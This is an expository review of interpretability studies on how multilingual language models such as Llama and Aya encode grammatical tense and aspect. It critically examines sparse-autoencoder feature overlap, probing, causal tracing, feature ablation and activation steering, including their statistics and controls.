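Past-tense forms can mark properties other than tense. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) notes that Russian past-tense verbs agree with their subjects in gender. For example, "he walked" is *khodil* and "she walked" is *khodila*. A feature could therefore rank highly for the Russian past tense because it responds to these gender endings.

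The same 2026 paper repeats its interventions with random labels, because a specific intervention should not carry over to meaningless categories. Researchers could run a similar control here by training a probe on random labels in each language and comparing the top 32 features. If those lists overlapped by 15%, only overlap between past-tense features beyond 15% would need a grammatical explanation.

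### Features for one language and features for many

Brinkmann and colleagues also counted how many languages each feature was influential in. The counts roughly follow a power law, with many features influential in only one language and far fewer in several. For most properties, a few features are influential in nearly every language. The appendix gives separate past-tense distributions for Llama and Aya. Each covers about 15 languages, because some languages don't mark tense on their verbs or have no labels for it.

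This pattern is compatible with a lot of sharing. Take 15 lists of 32 features, which have 480 places between them, and fill them with invented numbers:

| Kind of feature | Number of features | Places they fill |
|---|---|---|
| On all 15 lists | 10 | 150 |
| On three lists | 50 | 150 |
| On one list | 180 | 180 |

Of the 240 different features, 180 appear on only one language's list. But most of the features on an average list are shared. It contains 10 features found on every language's list, 10 found on three languages' lists, and 12 found on no other.

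For gender, feature 22860 was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark it. For the past tense, the researchers single out feature 10710 in Llama. It is active in the English text "When Mary was in the bed, she" and in similar German, Dutch and Finnish sentences, even though Finnish is not one of the 23 languages and had no probe.

However, all four examples begin with a word for "when" and contain a past form of "to be" ("was" in English and Dutch, *war* in German and *oli* in Finnish). A time clause introduced by German *als* or Dutch *toen* is normally in the past, so in those languages the first word already indicates the tense. The feature could detect words meaning "was", like the detectors in Pythia-70m but for several languages. It could also respond to "when" clauses about the past. Testing sentences with other verbs and no time clause would help to separate these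 possibilities.

The overlap also can't show whether a shared feature tracks past time in a language without past forms. The 23 languages include Chinese, Indonesian and Vietnamese, but these have no past endings to label in the treebanks. One way to test this would be to compare the activity of feature 10710 on Chinese stories about last year and about today.

### Removing the shared features

To test how much the probes rely on shared features, the researchers removed groups of features and measured the probes' performance again. They counted a feature as multilingual if it was in the top 32 for at least two languages. Removing all the multilingual features lowered average probe performance in Llama to 61%. The researchers then ranked these features by the number of languages they matter for and the average size of their effect. Removing only the top quarter lowered performance to 64%,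 so that quarter accounts for most of the drop.

Brinkmann and colleagues describe the result as "near-chance" but don't state the chance level. It would be 50% for a yes-or-no probe tested on equal numbers of past and other sentences, which would put the two results 11 and 14 points above chance. If 60% of the test sentences were past, a probe could reach 60% by always answering "past", and a result of 61% would mean almost nothing was left for the probe to detect. The results are also averages over all the properties, so they don't show how far accuracy fell for past tense.

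The researchers had chosen the features for their effect on these same probes, so removing them was almost certain to cause some drop. The comparison with features on only one language's list is more informative, and the researchers conclude from it that the probes depend mainly on shared representations. But a feature with a large effect is more likely to reach the top 32 in several languages, and the ranking for the top quarter also favors large effects. The comparison therefore doesn't separate how widely a feature is shared from how large its effect is. Removing multilingual and language-specific features with equally large effects would be a fairer test.

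On their project page, Brinkmann and colleagues say the ablation reduced the model's own accuracy at predicting grammatical properties, such as subject–verb agreement, to near chance. The paper, however, measured how well the probes performed, not which verbs the model chose.

### Changing the tense of a translation

The translation experiment tests what the model writes, using pairs of English, French, German and Turkish prompts that differ in tense. The German prompts, for example, mean "Lukas is going because he" and "Lukas went because he". For one pair per language, the table shows the verb in each prompt and the word that should come next.

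| Language | Verb in the prompt (present / past) | Expected next word (present / past) |
|---|---|---|
| English | is / was | sleeps / slept |
| French | marche / marchait | est / était |
| German | geht / ging | ist / war |
| Turkish | arıyor / aradı | hastadır / hastaydı |

The Turkish pair changes aspect as well as tense. *Arıyor* ("is calling") presents the call as ongoing, while *aradı* ("called") usually presents it as completed. French *marchait* presents the walking as ongoing or habitual, as *marche* also can.

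Llama translated each present-tense sentence from a prompt containing two example translations. The researchers recorded the maximum strength of a chosen past-tense feature over 20 million tokens of multilingual text. At every step of the translation, they set the feature to a multiple of that maximum at the last token and left the autoencoder's error unchanged. They then ran Llama on the finished translation without the intervention and applied the probe. The attempt succeeded if the probe classified this translation differently from one produced without the intervention.

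Rereading the text is a good precaution because the altered activations are gone by then, so the probe's output can change only if the words have changed. But it doesn't replace checking the verbs, since a nonsensical or much longer translation might also change the output.

The researchers tested 64 examples in each setting. They give the success rates for tense only in charts, one of which has a separate bar for each direction of translation. They conclude that one feature is often enough to change the output, but that for some properties it often isn't. With 64 examples, a success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 12 points, so small differences between languages could be due to chance.

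They also measured selectivity, the share of translations in which no probe for another property changed its answer. This differs from the selectivity of a probe, which compares real labels with random ones. Interference with other properties was generally very rare, but under this definition a feature that does nothing is perfectly selective. For example, if an intervention changes the tense of 32 out of 64 translations, also changes the grammatical number in 8 of those, and leaves the other 32 unchanged, its selectivity is 56/64, or 87.5%. Of the 32 translations it changed, only 24 (75%) changed in tense alone.

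Changing the tense can also change properties that had no probe. The model normally translated one Turkish news sentence into English as "The TV news is showing the white smoke rising from the chimney", followed by "of the plant". With the past-tense feature strengthened, it produced "A television news program showed a cloud of white smoke from the reactor." Changing only the tense would have given "was showing", but the intervention also removed the ongoing aspect and reworded much of the sentence.

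Because the feature is active at every step, it may also affect parts of the sentence that should stay the same. In another example, the researchers strengthened a feminine feature while Llama translated a sentence about a man greeted by Singapore's deputy prime minister. The German translation made both people women. A comparable test for tense would use a sentence such as "The teacher says that the shop closed yesterday and is open today", where a precise intervention should change only one verb.

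### What a probe uses and what the model uses

For this experiment, the researchers hand-picked the feature for each property whose activity was easiest to interpret. For each property and language, they tried different multiples of the maximum and kept those that worked best. They describe this tuning as significant on their project page. If they chose the features and multiples using the same sentences they used for the final test, the success rates are probably too high.

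The strengths also usually had to exceed any the researchers had observed in ordinary text. At extreme values, the model often produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. Success at such strengths is weak evidence that the model normally uses the feature. A better test would be to remove the feature while the model processes ordinary text. If feature 10710 matters after "When Mary was in the bed, she", removing it should make "slept" less likely relative to "sleeps".

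Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a large effect on a probe had no similar effect on what the model wrote. They report this anecdotally, without a count, and suggest that representing a property may differ from using it to generate text.

There are also simpler explanations. The probe uses a sum over the whole sentence, while the model predicts the next word from the last position, using only the information that attention has moved there. A feature active at "was" can raise the probe's score from any position, but its effect on the prediction of "slept" depends on whether a later attention head copies the right information. A feature may also detect a past form without making the model more likely to predict another, as seems to be the case for feature 28530 in Pythia-70m. Failure to steer the model isn't strong evidence that a feature is unimportant. The researchers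 cite work in which autoencoder features steered models less precisely than simple differences between average activations.

Researchers could instead rank the features at layer 16 in each language by their effect on the logit difference between two verb forms, such as "slept" and "sleeps", and then compare the top 32 across languages. The existing sentence pairs would make this possible in four languages. A high overlap would show that the model uses the same features to choose past forms in different languages, which the overlap between probes does not show.

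### Shared grammar or English grammar

A feature that Llama uses in every language might still represent the English past tense, with the model converting other languages into something close to English along the way. The researchers acknowledge that the shared concepts are probably biased towards English, and they cite earlier work which found that models trained mostly on English operate in a concept space closer to English than to other languages.

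The training text for the autoencoders adds to the uncertainty. To check whether Llama's autoencoder works outside English, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's version and measured the loss, the penalty for poor predictions of the next token:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with the autoencoder) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

A score of 1 means that the replacement leaves the loss unchanged, and 0 means that it raises the loss as much as setting the activations to zero. Llama's autoencoder scored 0.93 in English and French, 0.90 in German, 0.85 in Turkish and 0.81 in Chinese. If the normal loss were 2 and the loss with zeros were 12 in both English and Chinese, then based on the unrounded scores, the replacement would add 0.74 to the loss in English and 1.88 in Chinese, about two and a half times as much.

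An autoencoder that misses a feature found only in Turkish has to describe Turkish sentences with other features, many of which will also be active in English. This would make the languages look more alike than they are. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that autoencoders trained only on English poorly represent both language-specific features and patterns common to several languages. Losing the common patterns would lower the overlap instead. The paper is about controlling which language a model writes in, not about grammar, so it doesn't settle which effect is larger for tense. Repeating the comparison with autoencoders trained on equal amounts of each language would settle this.

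This uncertainty also affects the comparison between Llama and Aya. The overlaps in the two models were similar, which the researchers take as evidence that a model doesn't need a balanced mix of languages in training to develop shared grammar. But they trained both autoencoders on the same mostly English text, which may have made the models look more similar. The models also differ in ways other than their mix of languages.

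The evidence is also limited to one writing system. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) describes a finding that features associated with a language depend heavily on its script. Converting text from another script into the Latin alphabet activated a largely different set of features, even though the language was the same. All four languages in the translation experiment use the Latin alphabet, as do the four examples for feature 10710, so the study did not directly test whether strengthening a shared past-tense feature would work in Russian, Hindi or Arabic.

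Recent work on other parts of grammar partly supports sharing. Gidi and colleagues found that many of the attention heads involved in agreement attend in similar ways across languages, and that models reuse them most readily when two languages require the same grammatical operation. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms* reports little difference between interventions drawn from languages in general and those drawn from a single language family. For tense, by contrast, *TenseLoC* (2025) found the strongest transfer within families. If tense works like agreement, Llama may share more past-tense features between English and German, which both mark the past on the verb, than between either of them and Chinese. Overlap figures for individual language pairs would show whether it does.

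## Locating and changing tense in eight languages

In *TenseLoC*, published in November 2025, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues looked for the layers of a model where tense affects the next verb, then tried to change the model's choice of tense at those layers. They used Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer open model from Meta, and eight languages: English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Hindi and Thai.

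Tense seemed to affect the prediction most through attention around layer 16, halfway through the network. Strengthening some sparse-autoencoder features at layers 15 and 16 raised accuracy on an English multiple-choice test by up to 11 percentage points. But accuracy on the past tense rose by only 3 points, which could be due to chance, and the features chosen for the past tense helped more with the future tense.

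### Generated sentences

The researchers took simple clauses from Universal Dependencies, the collection that Brinkmann and colleagues used to compare features across 23 languages. Software then put the main verb of each clause into three tenses. For example, "We lacked sufficient information of an investigation" also appears with "lack" and "will lack". A parallel set adds a time adverb ("Yesterday", "Usually" or "Tomorrow") to each sentence. The full corpus has 18,580 training and 4,646 test examples.

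Generating the sentences keeps the other words the same but produces some odd results. One German example means "It had a length of metres", apparently because the extraction dropped a number. Thai verbs don't change for tense, so the Thai labels rely on separate words such as *jà* ("will").

The researchers saved the activation at the main verb, not at any auxiliary. This makes the future a special case in English, because "lack" is the same word in "We lack" and "We will lack". The two activations can differ only because attention has brought in information from "will".

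Linear probes could detect tense from the early layers onwards. The researchers don't report a control with random labels, so some of the early accuracy may come from memorised verb forms. Probes trained on one language worked best on related languages, with accuracy peaking around layer 25, and mostly did badly on Hindi and Thai. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) reports a similar decline for subject–verb agreement in 17 languages, with a correlation of −0.66 between accuracy and grammatical distance. When the researchers trained a tense probe on seven languages and tested it on the eighth, it identified the past better than the other two tenses in every language.

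### Causal tracing

To find out which layers matter for the prediction, the researchers used causal tracing. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed this form of patching to study how a model recalls facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researcher saves its activations.
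2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors of the important words, which usually makes the right answer less likely.
3. In the restored run, the noise is the same, but the researcher puts one saved activation back.

The result is the indirect effect of that activation:

indirect effect = probability of the right word in the restored run − its probability in the corrupted run

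In *TenseLoC*, each prompt was a sentence followed by the beginning of the same sentence. One prompt used "Lily the cat relaxed on the mat and she ate an apple", with the repetition stopping just before "ate". Llama continued with "ate", but it wrote "is" when the researchers added noise to the words that carry tense. They used five prompts per tense in each language and five draws of noise. They restored each layer together with its two neighbours, at a few positions such as the word just before the verb.

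Across languages and tenses, recovery peaked in the attention output around layer 16. The feed-forward neurons showed a smaller recovery near layer 15. The researchers suggest that tense information appears in those neurons first and that attention then picks it up in layers 15 to 18.

They call these layers "functionally necessary" for predicting tense, which the experiment can't show. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that restoring an activation tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. If two heads both carry the tense and either is enough, restoring one will bring back "ate" even though that head isn't necessary. To test necessity, the researchers would have to put the corrupted activation into the clean run and see whether "ate" becomes less likely.

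The location of the peak may also depend on the method. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding random noise with swapping important words for similar ones. In their tests of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the highest effect was two to five times as large with noise as with swapped words, and a clear peak nearly disappeared when they swapped words. Restoring several neighbouring layers together also produced sharper peaks than restoring them separately. They recommend swapping words because noise may disrupt the model in ways that ordinary text doesn't. Swapping would be easy for tense, since "relaxes" and "eats" could replace "relaxed" and "ate".

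A bigger problem is that the prompt already contains the answer. The model can copy "ate" from an earlier, identical string of words, and noise on "ate" disrupts the copying. Restoring the attention output might therefore bring back the word, not the past tense. The change from "ate" to "is" fits this explanation, since it replaced the verb as well as its tense. In another version of the prompt, the researchers put a present-tense sentence between the two past ones, and noise changed only the tense, from "ate" to "eats". But the added sentence contains "eats", so the model could have copied it from there. A better prompt would require a verb that hasn't appeared yet, and the researchers could then compare the logits of its past and present forms.

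### Finding features for each tense

The researchers then looked for tense features in layers 15 to 31 with two sets of sparse autoencoders. One was Llama Scope, a ready-made set trained mostly on English. They trained the other set themselves on Wikipedia text in English, Spanish, French, Indonesian, Vietnamese, Chinese and Japanese. Both limit the number of active features by keeping only the strongest ones for each token.

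To see where the features separate the tenses best, the researchers used k-means clustering. This method sorts the verbs into three groups with similar feature strengths, without using the tense labels. They then scored how well the groups matched the tenses:

V-measure = 2 × homogeneity × completeness / (homogeneity + completeness)

Homogeneity is 1 when each group contains only one tense, and completeness is 1 when all the verbs of each tense are in the same group. If homogeneity is 0.6 and completeness is 0.9, the V-measure is 1.08/1.5 = 0.72. The tenses were most distinct at layers 15 and 16.

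In a two-dimensional map of the features at layer 16, future verbs formed a tight group, while past and present verbs were mixed together. The researchers point out that the English future always has "will", whereas the past has "-ed" or an irregular form and the present has either no ending or "-s". This seems right, but it also means the tight group may reflect only the presence of "will" and not a general representation of the future. The past was the easiest tense to recognise in the probing test on unfamiliar languages, where the model can't rely on one word like "will".

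The researchers shortlisted features that scored well in both of two rankings. The first was based on how closely a feature's direction matches the vectors of individual words in the unembedding matrix, and the second on the weights of probes trained to tell one tense from the other two. The second ranking ignores whether a weight is positive or negative, so a feature that is strong evidence against the past can rank as highly for the past as one that is strong evidence for it.

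Other work suggests that such rankings are a poor guide to steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that features whose activity fits a concept often have little influence on the output. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores does not give the best results. *TenseLoC* acknowledges that its shortlist might miss weaker features or keep misleading ones, so it also tested the shortlisted features on 30 multiple-choice prompts per tense and kept those that improved accuracy. With only 30 prompts, one more correct answer raises accuracy by 3.3 points, so some features may have passed by luck.

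The final lists contain 6 features for the past, 11 for the present and 24 for the future. Every past and present feature is also on the future list, so the researchers found no feature useful only for the past.

### The multiple-choice test in English

A typical test prompt was "Yesterday, the dog ___ at the mailman", with the options "barks", "barked" and "will bark" in random order. The model had to answer with the letter of the correct option. Choosing a letter doesn't show whether the model would write in that tense. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) tests this on whole sentences, as the next section describes.

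The researchers used 500 test prompts per tense. While the model processed each prompt, they multiplied the strengths of the chosen features by a fixed number at layer 15, layer 16 or both. The table shows the accuracy for each tense when they changed the features on that tense's list.

| Change to the features | Past | Present | Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| Layer 15, × 2 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
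| Layer 15, × 5 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| Layer 16, × 2 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Layer 16, × 5 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Both layers, × 2 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Both layers, × 5 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Layer 15, × 0 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Layer 16, × 0 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Both layers, × 0 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.75 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The summary table in the main text gives 0.85 as the best result for the future, but in the appendix 0.85 is the result for the past features, and the future features reached 0.87. The abstract's "up to 11%" is a gain in percentage points. Only the present gains that much in the summary table, from 0.39 to 0.50, but in the appendix the future does too.

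Accuracy on the present tense had a lot of room to improve, since guessing among three options would give 0.33. The prompts may partly explain the low starting accuracy. If they use "Usually" for the present, as the sentence dataset does, then the past tense is also correct, as in "Usually, the dog barked at the mailman." Some of the 11 points could then reflect a shift between two acceptable answers.

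All these results come from the researchers' own autoencoders. When they inserted Llama Scope's autoencoders at both layers without changing any feature, accuracy fell to 0.13 for the past, 0.09 for the present and 0.14 for the future. The researchers attribute the drop to Llama Scope's high reconstruction error. Adding that error back, as Marks and colleagues did, would have left the model's answers unchanged in this test. Llama Scope's features were easier to recognise as temporal than those used for steering, and matched words such as "yesterday" and "tomorrow" more clearly.

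The two sets differ in more than their training languages, so the comparison doesn't show that multilingual training caused the difference in results. In a follow-up, *Multilingual Steering by Design*, Al Ghussin and colleagues trained English-only and multilingual autoencoders with the same design and amount of text. Multilingual training improved control of the output language less in Llama-3.1-8B than in Google's Gemma-2-9B.

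### Is the gain for the past real?

The past tense improved from 0.81 to 0.84, or by 15 prompts out of 500. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n prompts is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

This gives a standard error of about 0.018 for the accuracy of 0.81 and 0.016 for 0.84. If the two accuracies came from separate sets of prompts, the standard error of their difference would be about 0.024, and a gain of 0.03 could easily be chance. By the same calculation, the best gains for the present and the future are about 3.5 and 4.5 standard errors, so they are unlikely to be chance.

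However, the researchers used the same prompts with and without steering, so the uncertainty in the gain depends on how many answers changed. If steering corrected 20 answers and spoiled 5, the standard error of the gain would be √25 = 5 answers, and a gain of 15 would be convincing. If it corrected 50 and spoiled 35, the standard error would be √85, or about 9, and the same gain would again be within the range of chance. The paper doesn't give these counts. The 0.84 is also the best of six results with strengthened features, which makes a lucky result more likely.

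### Effects on the other tenses

Features that push the model towards the past should make it choose "barked" more often even after "Tomorrow", which would reduce its accuracy on future prompts. The next table shows the change in accuracy, in points, for each tense when the researchers multiplied a list of features by 5. Each row uses the layer setting that worked best for that list's own tense.

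| Features strengthened | Past prompts | Present prompts | Future prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past, layer 15 | +3 | −3 | +9 |
| Present, both layers | −9 | +11 | +5 |
| Future, layer 15 | +2 | −1 | +11 |

The past features raised accuracy on future prompts by 9 points, three times as much as on past prompts. This may be because all of them are also on the future list. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that these features push the model towards the past.

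The features may instead help the model match the adverb to the right option. Multiplying a feature has an effect only where it is already active, and every prompt contains all three verb forms. Strengthening a feature that responds to tense could therefore make the options easier to tell apart, whichever one is correct. To check this, the researchers would need to report how often the model chose each option, not just how often it was right.

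Such counts would also allow a test without adverbs. The paper claims that the effect of steering persists without words like "yesterday", but its steering prompts contain a time cue. If the researchers removed the cue, no option would be wrong, and the share of "barked" answers would show directly whether the features favour the past. The study's evidence without adverbs comes from the probes, the clustering and the causal tracing, although the tracing prompts contained other verbs in the target tense.

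### Why weakening the features did little

Setting the features to zero at both layers lowered accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. The researchers suggest that the model compensates with other features, because it spreads information about tense over many of them. They cite *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), in which the interpretability company Goodfire reports a similar pattern in Llama-3-8B. Strengthening one feature was usually enough to produce a behaviour, but preventing a behaviour often required setting several features to negative values. Goodfire suggests that later parts of the model may restore what is missing. The researchers did not set features to negative values in *TenseLoC*.

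Another, simpler explanation is that multiplying a feature by 5 changes it more than multiplying it by 0. A feature with a strength of 2 gains 8 in the first case and loses only 2 in the second. A fairer comparison is between doubling the features and setting them to zero, since both change the strength by the same amount. At both layers together, doubling raised accuracy by 1 point for the past, 3 for the present and 5 for the future, while setting the features to zero lowered it by 3, 2 and 1 points. The expected imbalance is clear only for the future, slight for the present and reversed for the past. Differences this small could be chance, so these results can be explained without assuming that the model compensated for anything.

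### English features in German

The researchers also used the features they found in English on a German version of the test. As before, each column shows the results for that tense's own features.

| Change to the features | Past | Present | Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Layer 15, × 5 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Layer 16, × 5 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Both layers, × 5 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
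| Layer 16, × 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Both layers, × 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.45 |

In the paper's summary table, the German results are mistakenly listed in a different order from the column headings, so weakening the present features at layer 16 appears to raise accuracy on the present from 0.60 to 0.72. The appendix shows that the 0.72 came from strengthening the features at both layers. Weakening them at layer 16 left accuracy at 0.60.

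The present features transferred well. At their most effective setting, they raised accuracy on the present by 12 points and lowered it by 10 on the past and 6 on the future, as expected from a push towards the present. Because the autoencoder's training text contained no German, this transfer makes it more likely that Llama uses some of the same features in both languages. The 5-point gain for the past is less certain, at about 1.7 standard errors if the two accuracies are treated as independent.

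The future features lowered accuracy on the German future tense by up to 8 points. The researchers think word order is the main reason, since German puts the main verb at the end in sentences with *wird* ("will"). They don't rule out effects of tokenization or word frequency.

Another explanation involves the feature lists and the test itself. Multiplying the future features by 5 at both layers raised accuracy on the German present by 9 points, probably because the future list includes every present feature. German speakers also often use the present tense for future events. *Morgen bellt der Hund*, literally "Tomorrow barks the dog", is a normal way to say that the dog will bark tomorrow. The test counts this answer as wrong, which may be why accuracy on the future was only 0.44 before any steering. Steering towards the present would then lower accuracy on the future even when the resulting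 sentence was good German.

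## Separate directions for tense and aspect

Choosing "barked" from a list of options, as Llama did in *TenseLoC*, is easier than writing a sentence in the past tense. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues pushed the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct towards a chosen tense or aspect while the models wrote whole sentences.

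When the models were free to write any sentence, steering produced the chosen tense for 94% of prompts in Llama and 96% in Qwen. It worked less well for aspect, and much less well when the model had to copy or convert a given sentence. The directions for tense and aspect were almost perpendicular, which the researchers take as a sign that the models represent the two independently. However, two random directions in such a large space would be almost perpendicular too, and steering one property often changed the other.

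### Twelve forms of a verb

English combines three tenses with four aspects, which gives twelve forms.

| Aspect | Past | Present | Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | drove | drives | will drive |
| Progressive | was driving | is driving | will be driving |
| Perfect | had driven | has driven | will have driven |
| Perfect progressive | had been driving | has been driving | will have been driving |

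The labels follow grammatical tense, so a good direction for "past" has to separate "had driven" from "has driven".

The researchers took 692 sentences with exactly one verb from a treebank with tense and aspect labels. Some of the twelve forms had fewer than ten examples, so GPT-4o wrote another 851 sentences, which brought the total to 1,543. After the researchers dropped some sentences to balance the classes, 348 remained for each tense and 261 for each aspect. They tested on 281 sentences from BIG-bench. Using a different source was a good choice because a classifier that had only learned to tell GPT-4o's style from the treebank's would do badly on it.

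### Probes that start with a list of words

The researchers trained linear probes on one vector per sentence:

sentence vector = sum of the token activations / √(number of tokens)

Dividing the sum over tokens by the square root of the number of tokens is a compromise between the plain sum that Brinkmann and colleagues used and an average. If every token contributes equally, a sentence four times as long gets twice the score, instead of four times the score as with a plain sum. The score still depends partly on length, which could help with aspect, since "will have been driving" has more tokens than "drove". Both the plain and the scaled sum gave better probes than the average.

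The best probes had an F1 score of 1.0 for tense and 0.98 for aspect in both models. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. For the twelve combinations of tense and aspect, the best scores were 0.93 in Llama and 0.92 in Qwen.

Scores for tense and aspect were already above 0.9 at the embedding layer, where attention has not yet moved any information between words. The sentence vector there is a sum of word vectors, so the probe has no information about word order. In English, the words alone are nearly enough to identify tense and aspect, because "will" marks the future and a form of "have" with a participle marks the perfect. The improvement in deeper layers, which was largest for the twelve combinations of tense and aspect, is better evidence that the models connect these words.

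### Computing a direction for the past

The simplest direction for "past" would be the average activation of past-tense sentences. But some entries of an activation vary widely among those sentences for reasons unrelated to tense, so a high average in such an entry is weak evidence. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, addressed this with a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for separating classes. They used it on words, for concepts such as "animal" that have no natural opposite. Klerings and colleagues extended it to whole sentences:

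direction = C⁻¹m / ‖C⁻¹m‖

vector for "past" = (direction · m) × direction

Here m is the mean activation of the past-tense sentences, and C is the covariance of their activations, a table of how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. The bars ‖ ‖ now mean ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Suppose activations have two entries, m is (2, 1), and the entries vary independently with variances of 4 and 1.

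1. Multiplying by C⁻¹ divides each entry of the mean by its variance, which gives (2/4, 1/1) = (0.5, 1).
2. The length of (0.5, 1) is √1.25 ≈ 1.118. Dividing by it gives the direction (0.447, 0.894).
3. The mean extends 0.447 × 2 + 0.894 × 1 ≈ 1.789 along this direction.
4. The vector for "past" is 1.789 × (0.447, 0.894) = (0.8, 1.6).

The mean is larger in the first entry, but the vector points mostly along the second because past-tense sentences agree more closely there.

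The method computes each direction without using the other classes, so it doesn't force "past" and "future" apart. But it is sensitive to entries that hardly vary. A third entry with a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01 would change the result of step 1 to (0.5, 1, 10) and dominate the direction. Its variance might be that low only by chance, which is a considerable risk with 348 sentences per tense and 4,096 entries per activation in Llama. That is also too few sentences to determine a full covariance table, so the researchers used a pseudo-inverse, which ignores every direction in which the sentences don't vary.

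### Clusters and angles

When the researchers projected Qwen's vectors for the test sentences onto the three tense directions, the vectors formed three clusters. A similar plot for aspect had four. Differences between the classes accounted for 72% of the variance in Qwen's tense plot and 70% in its aspect plot, compared with slightly over 60% in Llama. The researchers describe the separation as moderate because some sentences are hard to classify. For example, "Tomorrow I leave for Paris" has a present form but refers to the future.

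These plots and figures come from the embedding layer (labelled layer 0). The clusters therefore show that sentences in different tenses contain different words, not how the model organises tense after processing the sentence.

To compare tense with aspect, the researchers subtracted one vector from another:

tense contrast = vector for future − vector for past

aspect contrast = vector for progressive − vector for perfect

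They plotted Llama's activations at layer 7 along these two lines, and the past perfect, past progressive, future perfect and future progressive each formed a cluster in its own corner. These clusters are more convincing than those at layer 0 because attention has had several layers to combine the words. The cosine between the two contrasts was 0.02, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction.

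A contrast between two values can't represent a property with three or four. The researchers argue that the difference between any two tenses lies along the same line, so the choice of pair doesn't matter. That would require the three tense vectors to end on one line. But they also report that these vectors are roughly perpendicular to each other. Three perpendicular vectors of equal length end at the corners of an equilateral triangle, so the cosine between future minus past and present minus past would be 0.5.

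An appendix covers all the contrasts at the layers where steering worked best. The average cosine between a tense contrast and an aspect contrast was 0.045 in Llama and 0.118 in Qwen. The researchers don't say whether they averaged absolute values. If they didn't, positive and negative cosines could have cancelled out. For example, cosines of 0.30 and −0.21 average 0.045, although neither pair of directions is close to perpendicular.

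### What a right angle proves

Perpendicular directions have one definite benefit, which *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) describes as an absence of cross-talk. If a later part of the model reads aspect by projecting the activation onto an aspect direction, moving the activation along a perpendicular tense direction won't change the reading. A move of 10 along the tense direction changes the aspect reading by 0.2 if the cosine between the two directions is 0.02, and by about 1.2 if it is 0.118. We can't infer from the angle whether any later layer reads aspect this way.

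A right angle between two directions is unsurprising. Independent random vectors become nearly perpendicular as their number of entries n grows, and the cosine between them has a standard deviation of about 1/√n. For Llama that is 1/√4096 ≈ 0.016, so a cosine of 0.02 is ordinary for two directions unrelated to each other or to grammar.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues raised this objection to the work of Park and colleagues in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. They applied the same method to made-up categories of unrelated objects and still found nearly perpendicular directions. The directions for joy and sadness also looked perpendicular, though one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Even random, untrained word vectors gave similar results. Part of the criticism concerns a step that rescales the vectors before comparing them, which pushes them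 apart. Klerings and colleagues don't describe such a step, but the baseline for random directions applies to their work as well.

A cosine also depends on the units of measurement. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but if the first entry were measured in units a third the size, they would become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine would be 0.8. For this reason, Park, Choe and Veitch derive a special way of measuring angles in an earlier paper, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2023), and stress how much the choice matters.

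The result does rule out a strong overlap between the two contrasts tested, because the cosine would have been far from zero if Llama had represented "future" and "progressive" with nearly the same direction. Later work supports some of the geometry Park and colleagues described. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) calls this geometry real and robust, but traces it to how often words appear near one another and finds that it doesn't require exactly perpendicular directions.

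A better test of independence would use the grid of twelve forms. Researchers could estimate the past direction from simple and progressive sentences alone, then check whether it separates "had driven" from "has driven". If it did, the model would have to represent the past similarly across aspects, since the choice of units could not produce that result by accident.

### Pushing the model towards a tense

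For steering, the researchers used each direction at length one and multiplied it by a strength α. They changed the activation h at one layer, always at the latest token, and repeated this at every step as the model wrote. With t for the direction of the target tense and s for that of the source, the tense they wanted to replace, the three methods were:

- **Target addition:** h + αt
- **Source subtraction:** h + αt − αs
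- **Projection subtraction:** h + αt − (h · s)s

If the target direction is (1, 0), the source direction is (0, 1), the activation is (0.5, 2) and α is 5, target addition gives (5.5, 2), which leaves the old tense in place. Source subtraction gives (5.5, −3), which pushes the old-tense component well below zero. Projection subtraction gives (5.5, 0), which removes exactly that component.

Unlike the multiplication of features in *TenseLoC*, adding a vector has an effect even when the activation contains no trace of the target tense.

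The researchers tested steering on three tasks. In the first, the model answered one of 83 prompts such as "Generate a single sentence:". In the second, it copied a sentence after seeing two examples of copying. In the third, it converted a sentence from one form to another, such as "I have been walking through the park" to "I have walked through the park", again after two examples. In the copying and conversion tasks, steering works against the prompt, because the examples call for one form and the researchers steer towards another.

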